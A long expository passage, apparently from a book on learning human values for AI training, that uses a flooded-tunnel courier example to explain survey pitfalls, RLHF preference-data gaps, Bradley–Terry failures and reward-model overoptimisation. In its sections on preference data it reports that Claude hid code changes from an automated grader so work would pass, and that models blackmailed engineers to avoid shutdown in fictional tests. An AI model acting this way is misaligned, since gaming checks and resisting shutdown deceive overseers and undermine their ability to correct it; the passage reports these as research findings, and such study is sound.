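Even accurate knowledge of people's moods might not show how much they value a situation. In research by Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and others, patients with a colostomy reported being about as happy as former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Yet the current patients said they would give up around 15% of their remaining years to have normal bowel function again. The colostomy therefore seems much worse when judged by what patients would sacrifice to be rid of it than when judged by their mood. An analyst has to decide which measure the machine should use before asking anyone.

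In the tunnel case, adaptation matters for a driver who survives with a lasting injury, but not for ten minutes of terror or for a driver who drowns. Survivors are also a selected group, because the drivers whom the flood harmed most can't reply.

### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices pose a deeper problem than inaccurate prediction. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, as when someone blind from birth first sees colour. It is personally transformative if it changes what the person fundamentally cares about. Paul's main example, having a child, may be both.

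Paul's argument starts from the standard account of rational choice, which requires people to assign a value to each outcome. If the value of being a parent depends on what it is like, people can't assign it before they have children. Asking parents doesn't solve the problem, because parents have come to care about different things, and people without children can't know whether they would change in the same way. Paul suggests that people should instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

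Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future values as one more uncertainty. Someone who sees a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 20 to them, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10, can assign it an expected value of 8. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn from testimony that an outcome would be good for them even if they don't know what it is like. Paul worries that people who choose this way treat themselves as average members of a population and ignore their own point of view.

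That worry is less pressing for an analyst, who has to judge the courier from outside anyway. The change in values is a harder problem. If someone dreads a new life beforehand but would be glad of it afterwards, the two judgements conflict even though neither is a mistake about facts. Averaging them would hide the conflict, and counting only the later one could justify almost any change that made people approve of it.

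Most avoided situations are less puzzling. Paul accepts that people can rationally avoid being eaten by a shark without knowing what it is like, because it would be terrible however it felt. The same applies to drowning in a tunnel. Her argument is a much greater obstacle to asking people about new ways of living, such as having senses no human has had.

### Judging an outcome or judging a decision

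People who watch two clips and choose one may be comparing what happened or how well someone acted. Most algorithms assume the first. They take the probability of preferring a clip to depend on its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best available ones. When actions have certain results and there is no discounting:

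regret = best achievable value at the start − (reward during the clip + best achievable value at the end)

The difference matters especially inside avoided situations, where someone can act perfectly and still end up with a terrible outcome. Suppose one clip shows a driver at the fork who could take the main road for 10 but turns into the tunnel, and the clip stops before the van reaches deep water. In a second clip, the van is already in rising water, and the driver escapes but loses the parcels.

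| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best value at the start | Best value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning into the tunnel | 0 | 10 | −500 | 510 |
| Escaping from the water | −200 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges outcomes within the clips will prefer the first, and someone who judges decisions will prefer the second. If the courier picks the second and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will assign a higher reward to losing the parcels in a flood than to driving along a dry stretch of tunnel.

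Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on partial return don't always do so, for example when people choose without noise. But the proof assumes that the data include every possible pair of clips, so we would still need to ask people about the tunnel. The optimal policies also don't determine how bad each outcome is. And people can report regret only if they recognise good decisions, which is difficult in a situation they have never faced.

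Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences in a simple delivery game better than partial return did. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could change which of these quantities people's answers followed. They taught everyone the game's rewards, so that any difference would come from how people expressed their preferences. Training people to calculate either quantity clearly moved their answers towards it, with ten people in each group. When they trained people in one game and questioned them in another, only the training in partial return still had a significant effect. People reported that the regret training was harder to follow.

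Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the difference could have been due to chance. In a version of the game that involved luck, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path led. This moved answers significantly towards regret, which they had not intended. A question that seems clear to its author may therefore measure something other than what the author intended, so an analyst has to test it.

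### Choosing, wording and checking the questions

An analyst could put these findings into practice for the tunnel as follows.

1. **Start from a decision.** To settle what the machine should do when both roads close, ask whether the courier would rather stay at home or enter the tunnel. ReQueST's four aims can suggest further cases, especially ones that the current reward model rates highly but nobody has checked.

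2. **Specify the event.** State how deep the water is, how long it lasts, what the driver can do and what happens afterwards. Someone who knows about floods should check the description or simulation before the courier sees it. To learn the courier's values rather than their beliefs, give the probabilities explicitly, and ask separately what the courier thinks they are.

3. **Separate outcomes from decisions.** To measure an outcome, say that the van is in the tunnel through no fault of the driver and ask which of two complete endings would be worse. To measure a decision, show the same starting point and the same information for both options. Have a few people explain their answers aloud to find out which question they are really answering.

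4. **Tie the answers to a known scale.** Let the courier choose between a flooded tunnel and outcomes whose values their behaviour has already revealed, or between a small risk of the tunnel and a certain delay. Direct ratings such as "9 out of 10 for badness" don't show whether the tunnel is twice or a thousand times as bad as a traffic jam.

5. **Include questions with checkable answers.** Ask how often the courier would choose the main road over the side road, and compare the reply with the log. Make some safe choices real, such as a small payment for a longer route, to measure how much this courier exaggerates. The result is weaker evidence about exaggeration over a disaster.

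6. **Vary the scale and the wording.** Losing 100 parcels should usually be worse than losing one, and a risk of 1 in 100 should matter more than a risk of 1 in 1,000. If answers barely change when the harm grows tenfold, use them at most to tell which outcomes are bad. If they change greatly when only the wording does, report both versions.

7. **Ask people with experience too.** Drivers who have escaped from floods can correct what the courier imagines. Record their answers separately, along with how long ago it happened and who could not be asked. Where their judgements differ from the courier's, find out whether they disagree about the facts or have come to care about different things.

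8. **Recheck the labels that matter most.** Have a second person review every case that someone marked as unsafe and a sample of those marked safe. Then compare the implied loss with the range from the courier's flood-day choices. If the survey gives 50,000, look for the cause before averaging the two.

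## Checking what a preference dataset for a language model covers

AI companies collect similar judgements on a much larger scale when they train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a system that predicts how people would rate other answers. Suppose a delivery company trains a chatbot to advise its couriers, and nobody compared advice to drive into a flooded tunnel with other advice. The system will still give such advice a score, so the company has to examine the dataset to discover that these comparisons are missing.

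### How developers use preference data in 2026

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

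The largest companies still use human comparisons in this process. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material it used to train Gemini after the initial training on web text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". According to the model's system card, Anthropic also engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

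Developers combine these comparisons with other sources of guidance, including written principles and feedback from AI systems. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its models to have and says that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". In 2024, Anthropic described a method in which Claude wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of character traits, so no human had to compare them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models balance human and AI preferences.

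The third source is automatic checks, which work where a program can verify an answer, as in mathematics. They cover only what the program examines. Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid changes to code from the automated grader so that its work would pass.

These sources leave different gaps. A written principle about protecting life applies to flooded tunnels even if no rater has seen one mentioned, but a person or a model still has to recognise that it applies. An AI judge can compare any two answers that someone produces, including ones too unpleasant to show people, but it may share the mistakes of the model it is judging.

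### Where the gaps enter

The first gaps come from the choice of prompts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the alignment data for its Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents with access to a company's systems, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. When Anthropic then ran a smaller version of its training process on a smaller model, the rate of bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

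Even with the right prompts, raters can compare only the answers that the model samples. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current family of models, because each family has its own patterns. These comparisons cover the model's usual answers well but include few of its rare ones. If a model recommends the tunnel once in 10,000 answers and raters see four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they have a 67% chance of never seeing that recommendation, which later training could make far more common.

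Filters then remove some of what the model did produce. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce the amount of harmful or sensitive content in its training data. Any filter that removes harmful answers also removes comparisons showing how much worse they are than other answers. Other filters serve technical purposes. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how well a model uses tools, drops the most complicated examples so that more training attempts succeed. *RightDiff* (2026) has an AI model annotate pairs from public preference datasets and discards an annotation if its verdict contradicts the original label. This removes many errors, but it probably also removes the cases on which careful judges disagree.

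Refusals can also keep dangerous answers out of a preference dataset. If the chatbot refuses every request for help with driving through floodwater, raters see two refusals and choose the more polite one. The dataset may then contain thousands of comparisons about floods but no dangerous answers.

The rating process also leaves gaps. An employer may reasonably spare raters the most distressing material, and raters may skip answers they find disturbing or can't understand. Raters are then least likely to judge the worst answers, so the comparisons are missing not at random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets usually don't record what raters had seen before, how long they had been working or how the company assigned their tasks. An analyst therefore often can't tell whether raters skipped a comparison or never received it.

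Prolonged strain may change what raters reward. If it pushed most raters in the same direction, collecting more labels would not average out the effect. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

Finally, some feedback comes from ordinary users, who are not a random sample. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user submits feedback, for example with a thumbs-up button, or otherwise gives permission. A courier who follows the chatbot's advice into a flood is unlikely to submit any. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT unless they opt out.

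### The Bradley–Terry model and two ways it fails

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the noisy choice rule for two options with a noise scale of 1, so equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

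Raters never have to say how good an answer is in absolute terms, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as one of the method's conveniences. But only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for the courier's two roads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

This is harmless as long as comparisons link all the answers. Suppose a courier tells the chatbot that both roads are closed, and the chatbot could give four answers. Raters prefer "call the depot" to "wait at home" 73% of the time, a gap of 1. They prefer "drive through the flooded tunnel slowly" to "drive through it fast" 88% of the time, a gap of 2. Nobody compares either of the first two answers with either of the last two.

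| Answer | First set of scores | Second set of scores | Third set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the depot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through slowly | −8 | 2 | 102 |
| Drive through fast | −10 | 0 | 100 |

All three sets fit the data perfectly, and more comparisons of the same two kinds would not favour one over the others. A chatbot trained on the second or third set would send the courier into the tunnel. The dataset records "drive through slowly" as the better answer in 88% of its comparisons. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

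The link between the two groups can be indirect. If raters sometimes choose driving through slowly over "drive to the tunnel and look", and sometimes choose "drive to the tunnel and look" over waiting at home, the two gaps add up to the missing gap between driving through slowly and waiting at home. In practice, a reward model is a neural network that scores text, so it will produce some gap between the groups even without a link, but that gap will depend on how the network extrapolates from the wording of other answers.

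The model fails in a different way when one kind of answer always loses. Suppose raters compare "drive through slowly" with "wait at home" 50 times and choose waiting every time. A gap of 5 would produce this result 71% of the time, and a gap of 10 would produce it 99.8% of the time. A larger gap always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. At a gap of about 2.8, the probability is 5%, so the data show with 95% confidence only that the gap is at least about 2.8. The courier's refusals put the same kind of one-sided limit on the tunnel's value.

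Developers usually prevent infinite scores with regularisation, which penalises extreme values or stops training early. The penalty then determines the size of the fitted gap. The table shows the fitted gap after the same 50 losses if the developer adds a penalty of strength × gap² / 2.

| Strength of the penalty | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 8.7 |

Losing every time also hides differences between bad answers. If driving slowly and driving fast each lose all 50 of their comparisons with waiting at home, those 100 comparisons don't show which of the two is worse. Raters could help by reporting how strongly they prefer an answer, and some early projects gave them an eight-point scale for this. But Lambert reports that developers reduced those ratings to a choice between A and B before training the reward model, which discards the information about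 severity.

The mathematician Lester Ford published a condition in 1957 that rules out both failures. For every way of dividing the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that has beaten an answer from the other group at least once. If this condition holds, the best-fitting scores are finite and unique except for the zero point.

### When comparisons support predictions about new answers

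Even finite, unique scores for the answers in a dataset don't guarantee good predictions about other answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) frame this as a causal inference problem. They treat the prompt and the two answers as something like a medical treatment, and the rater's choice as its outcome. They then set out four conditions that would let an analyst predict the outcomes of treatments nobody has tried.

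Consistency requires that the rater would make the recorded choice whenever they faced that prompt and those answers. It fails if the choice depends on something else, such as which answer appeared first or what the rater had just read.

The second condition is that nothing unrecorded affects both which comparisons people see and what they prefer (no confounding). This condition is hard to satisfy because chatbot users write their own prompts. For example, perhaps only reckless couriers ask how to drive through a flood. Their preferences would then be the only evidence about such answers, and the reward model would apply them to a cautious courier who asked the same question for the first time.

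Positivity requires that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing with every prompt. Text datasets can't meet this requirement in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 pieces each, and almost none of them will ever appear in any dataset.

The fourth condition, positivity over latent features, is more realistic. It assumes that people's preferences depend on a limited number of underlying features, such as whether an answer is true, safe or polite. The dataset then needs to include every relevant combination of features rather than every text. But nobody has a complete list of these features. If an analyst's list leaves out whether the effects of following advice can be undone, a dataset may seem complete even though it contains no advice with irreversible effects.

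Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when these conditions fail. In one experiment, they varied how strongly features were correlated in the training data and tested the reward model on data with a different pattern. Its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% as the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

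The other experiment varied users' aims and the types of prompt. When each aim occurred only with its own type of prompt, accuracy on shifted data stayed below 55%. If couriers who care about speed ask only about dry roads, for instance, and those who care about safety ask only about floods, no comparison shows what a courier who cares about speed wants in a flood. A better algorithm can help when the overlap between aims and prompt types is small, but when there is none it has to rely on assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions in data collection. For example, a company could show flood questions to a random selection of couriers.

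### Correcting for users who give no feedback

Feedback from ordinary users is cheap and plentiful, so researchers have tried to correct for the users who don't respond. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses two problems with clicks, copies and upvotes. This feedback contains errors, and people give it mostly to answers they feel strongly about. The method adjusts the training objective for the expected errors and reweights the answers by their estimated chance of receiving feedback, as with the courier's scores for wet and dry drives.

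Suppose 900 couriers are mildly pleased with an answer and 100 are furious. If 2% of the pleased couriers and half of the furious ones respond, the company receives 18 positive reactions and 50 negative ones. Reweighting the reactions by these response rates recovers the original 900 and 100. Wang and colleagues report that chatbots trained with CausalRM improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model handles harmful requests. But the weights are only as accurate as the estimated response rates. If furious couriers respond more often for reasons that can't be predicted from the available data, the analyst faces the same problem as with the courier who swiped the rating question away after bad drives.

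Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider a harder case, in which the company sees only positive actions such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in the mood to act:

copied = liked × acted

An answer that nobody copied could therefore have been liked by a user who did not act, disliked by a user who would have acted if they had liked it, or disliked by a user who would not have acted either way. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each case and uses these estimates to train the reward model.

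How likely it is that a user disliked an answer they didn't copy depends heavily on the kind of question. Suppose users like 80% of answers of each kind and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer has only a 29% chance of being one they liked. If they copy just 5% of the conversational answers they like, an uncopied conversational answer has a 79% chance. A reward model trained to treat both as dislikes would learn that conversational answers are bad.

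In tests on three datasets, ImplicitRM predicted users' true preferences better than a simple method that counts every uncopied answer as disliked. On a safety dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in preferences, compared with 55% for the simple method. On a helpfulness dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%. The researchers then used the safety reward models to train a chatbot, which scored 0.93 on HarmBench with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simple method.

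These results come from simulated users. The researchers took datasets in which every answer had a label and hid labels according to rules they chose. Real logs would be harder to interpret because a copying rate determines only the product of two probabilities: that a user likes an answer, and that they copy an answer they like. A rate of 10% fits users who like every answer and copy one in ten, but also users who like one answer in five and copy half of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but the proof does not provide a way to check those estimates against a log that contains only copies.

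Neither method can help with answers that no user ever saw. An answer enters the log only if the chatbot shows it and a user then reacts, and the methods correct only for whether users react. ImplicitRM's training objective is a sum over the prompts and answers in the log, so an answer that the chatbot never showed contributes nothing to it. In CausalRM, such an answer has no chance of receiving feedback, so its weight would be one divided by zero.

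### Auditing a dataset

A developer can look for these gaps before training. The first step is to list outputs of concern. The list should come from sources outside the dataset, such as accident reports, adversarial tests and the company's written principles, because a list based on the dataset would have the same gaps. For the couriers' chatbot, the list might include advice to enter a flooded tunnel, a false claim that a road is open, and, if the chatbot can use tools, changing a delivery plan without permission. The list should also cover things the current model never does but a more capable one might.

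Next, the developer counts how often each output appears, how many different prompts it appears with, how often it wins and loses, and whether the labels came from people, an AI judge or an automatic check. Three hundred comparisons from three prompts are much weaker evidence than 300 from 300 different prompts. Counting before and after each filter helps, because a sudden drop shows which filter created the gap. A developer who can read only a sample may miss some cases. For example, if they read 3,000 random comparisons out of 100,000 and none mentions the tunnel, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 100 comparisons in the whole dataset mention it.

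The third step is to check which answers are connected by comparisons. Most individual answers appear in only one comparison, so the developer has to sort them into types, such as "tells the courier to wait", and count the wins between types in both directions. This assumes that answers of the same type are about equally good. If a type is never compared with another type, its score is arbitrary, and if it only loses, its score depends on the penalty. A few comparisons give only a rough estimate. If two types have each won five comparisons against the other, the estimated gap between their scores is 0, with a sampling error of about 0.6 in either direction.

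The fourth step is to check combinations of features, because a type of answer can have plenty of wins and losses and still always appear with the same other features. Suppose the counts for the couriers' chatbot are as follows.

| | Curt answers | Polite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Dangerous advice | 300 | 0 |

The reward model's training data contains evidence that dangerous advice is bad and perhaps that politeness is good, but no evidence about dangerous advice given politely, which is how a chatbot trained to be polite would give it.

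Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of check on 2,500 comparisons from a popular public dataset. They counted how often each of five features appeared in only the chosen answer, only the rejected answer, both or neither. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

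To find out whether reward models had learned too much from such imbalances, they rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, then compared the models' choices with people's. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon but only about 15% of the pairs about structure, even though the imbalance was larger for structure. People often like lists, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. The counts show which features to investigate, but a controlled comparison is still needed to tell whether the reward model has got them wrong.

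The last step is to collect the missing comparisons. Raters should compare an isolated type of answer with several well-connected ones. For a type that always loses, more comparisons with good answers are inefficient, because if the true gap is 10, an upset happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. It is better to add intermediate answers, such as driving to the tunnel to look or walking in to check the depth, and have raters compare each answer with the next. With five steps of 2 each, raters would pick the worse answer about 12% of the time at every step. One hundred comparisons per step, or 500 in all, would give the total gap with a sampling error of about 0.7. This relies on the Bradley–Terry model holding across all the steps, which the developer can partly test by also comparing answers two steps apart.

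Developers can fill in missing combinations by rewriting existing answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rewritten answer exaggerated one feature and was labelled as worse. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general test stayed about the same. Labelling the exaggerated answer as worse in every case is risky because people sometimes prefer it, so human raters should judge at least a sample of the pairs.

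Some of the new comparisons should go into a test set instead of the training data. A test set drawn at random from the old dataset has the same gaps, so a reward model can score well on it and still fail on polite, dangerous advice.

Anthropic's later work on blackmail suggests that close copies of the test are not the best way to fill a gap. The company first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to its tests, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When it rewrote the same examples so that the model also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. It then achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, even though these looked little like the tests. All of these examples were demonstrations rather than comparisons, so the lesson may not fully apply to reward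 models.

Anthropic also found that, after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from its training. So a developer who has filled the gaps on the original list should also test the system on situations the list never included.

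## Training and acting when some values remain unknown

Even a careful audit of a dataset will miss something, and training can turn a rare error in a reward model into a common one. Suppose the reward model for the couriers' chatbot scores every answer correctly except advice to drive through the flooded tunnel, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the answers in its data. Ordinary answers are worth 0 and this advice is worth −9, but the reward model scores it 1. Being wrong by 10 on one answer in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average error, so a test on similar data would barely reveal the mistake. If the trained chatbot gives that advice half the time, the mistake adds 5 to the average error on its answers.

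### Why optimisation magnifies errors

The chatbot that best balances high scores against RLHF's penalty for leaving the starting model follows a formula much like the noisy choice rule:

share after training ∝ share before training × exp(score / penalty strength)

With a penalty strength of 0.11, the tunnel advice has a weight of 0.0001 × exp(1 / 0.11), or about 0.89, and all the other answers together have a weight of about 1, so the chatbot recommends the tunnel 47% of the time. Its average score rises by almost half a point, but the true average falls by more than four points.

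If the reward model had instead erred by 10 in the other direction and scored the advice at −19, the chatbot would have stopped giving it and the error would have done no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score is also harmless, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Training can favour a bad answer even when the reward model scores common answers accurately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three. Strong optimisation then makes that answer more likely.

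Developers can run into the same problem without any training if they have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The tunnel recommendation would get the highest score whenever it appeared. If the model recommends the tunnel once in 10,000 answers, choosing from 512 answers would give users that advice about 5% of the time.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low average error on its own data, but the policy that scores best under it has high regret. In the paper, regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

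One of their theorems is reassuring. If every action in every situation has some probability of appearing in the data, then a low enough average error guarantees low regret. The difficulty is how low it has to be. Lukas Fluri, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives a sufficient condition for training without a penalty. In the most favourable case it reduces to:

average error / range of rewards < 0.71 × probability of the rarest action × tolerated regret

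If the rarest action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the developer tolerates a regret of 0.1, the error must stay below about 7 millionths of the range. The chatbot's error of 0.001 is about 110 millionths of its range of 9. A better proof could relax the condition by at most a factor of 1.4. The condition is much harder to meet with real text datasets, because almost every possible answer is far rarer than 1 in 10,000.

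The other theorems concern which datasets are safe for a fixed error. Suppose the developer accepts an average error of 1% of the range, and some bad policy uses only actions that make up less than 1% of the data. A reward model can then stay within the accepted error while overrating those actions so much that the bad policy scores best, as long as it is right about everything else.

Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are 100 non-overlapping ways of giving dangerous advice, such as in 100 languages, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less and will be rare enough for the reward model to overrate it. Fluri's own example is a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

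Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training with common forms of regularisation, including the penalty that RLHF uses. A low enough error again guarantees that training won't make the policy worse than it was at the start, provided that the starting policy can be improved. But for any fixed error, the guarantee fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting model gives rarely enough. Language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers, so this condition is probably easy to meet.

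All of these are worst-case results. They show that a reward model with a low test error can still be disastrous, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. A low test error therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is safe, though it is still better than a high one.

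### The coverage coefficient

In the chatbot example, an error of 0.001 becomes 5 because the trained chatbot gives the tunnel advice 5,000 times as often as it appears in the data. The largest ratio of this kind, over all prompts x and answers y, is the coverage coefficient:

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π is the trained policy and μ is the distribution of answers in the data. The policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the data. If the policy gives an answer that could never appear in the data, C is infinite and the data place no limit on the policy's error.

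In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this coefficient to compare two ways of training on preferences. Offline methods learn only from the recorded comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. The online method they study first fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then repeatedly samples new answers from the current chatbot, scores them with the reward model, and applies the penalty to them.

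Suppose raters compared "call the depot" with "wait at home" and preferred calling 88% of the time. The starting model gave each of these answers half the time and never mentioned the tunnel. With a penalty strength of 1, the DPO loss is the same for the following two chatbots.

| Answer | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Call the depot | 88% | 44% |
| Wait at home | 12% | 6% |
| Drive through the tunnel | 0% | 50% |

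The comparisons determine only the ratio between the first two answers, which is the same in both columns. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods like DPO need global coverage, which means C must be bounded for every possible policy. The data would therefore have to give every possible answer some minimum probability.

Online training rules out the second chatbot because half of its new answers would be ones the starting model never gives, which carry an infinite penalty. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the penalty keeps the trained chatbot within a fixed distance of the starting model. The method therefore needs only local coverage, which limits C for policies within that distance.

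The local coefficient can still be very large. The usual distance, the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that moves from recommending the tunnel once in 10,000 times to half the time has a KL divergence of only 3.9, even though C is 5,000. When Song and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, the divergences ranged from 27 to 69, easily large enough to allow changes of this size in rare answers.

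They also added the penalty on new answers to DPO. On the larger of two summarising models, this reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%.

### New answers need a judge

Two later results help explain why learning from the current chatbot's own answers works so well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty limits how much more common any answer can become under the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is a factor of exp(1 / penalty strength). An algorithm can therefore act on its current best estimates (greedy sampling) without adding a bonus or a deduction for uncertainty.

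This limit's usefulness depends on the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1, no answer can become more than 2.7 times as common. At 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, enough to make a one-in-10,000 answer the most common one. The same factor appears in their guarantee for online learning, so that guarantee is also weak when the penalty is weak.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that collects new comparisons of the current chatbot's answers in every round. Each round brings the chatbot closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and the next comparisons are more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), while a learner restricted to the starting model's answers may need a number that grows with 1/ε². For an error of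 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. *Can RLHF Be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that, in penalised training, how well a policy covers the best policy depends on how close to optimal it already is.

Wu's and Kim's online algorithms receive a preference label for each new pair of answers, and the label is correct at least on average. In Song's version of online training, only the reward model trained on the old answers scores the new ones.

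Before training, a batch of 1,000 answers from the chatbot probably contains no tunnel advice. After training, about 470 of 1,000 answers contain it, so a person who reads a few dozen will see the problem and can label it. If the reward model scores the batch instead, it gives all 470 a score of 1, and more samples only repeat the mistake.

A human judge can be mistaken too. A rater who wrongly believes the city has drained the tunnel will approve the advice every time. Kim and colleagues warn that repeatedly training a model on one AI annotator's judgements can make it fit that annotator's quirks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that even with human judges, retraining the reward model on updated feedback slows the damage, but by less each time. Collecting new samples can also be dangerous when each one is an actual trip by a delivery robot, rather than advice about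 a flooded tunnel that a rater can safely read.

### Reward models outside their training data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that as a language model trains against a learned reward model, the score it gets from the reward model can keep rising after its real quality has started to fall. In recent experiments, the same pattern appeared when the test questions differed from the training data, and the fall was sometimes steeper.

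*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. It then tested them on questions outside the training set, using both the same type of score and a more trusted one. In medicine, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the other score kept rising to 72%. In science, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

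Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score from a reward model. They used a small language model from 2024 and questions with known answers. To detect unusual answers, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical maths answers. A large prediction error suggests an unusual answer, so they subtracted the error from the score. They also tried ignoring the score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error.

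| How they chose among 512 answers | School maths, correct | Hard reasoning, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus the penalty for unusual answers | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Least unusual answer, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 22.1% |

With fewer answers to choose from, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% on maths and 17.3% on reasoning. The reasoning questions were unlike anything in the second network's training, and using the reward model's score at all made the results on them worse. A developer who had tested only on maths would have concluded that combining the reward model with the second network was best.

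Choosing a better reward model from a public ranking may not solve the problem. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selected new test cases adaptively instead of using a fixed set of labelled answers, and its ranking of reward models differed considerably from earlier rankings.

### Ways to limit the damage

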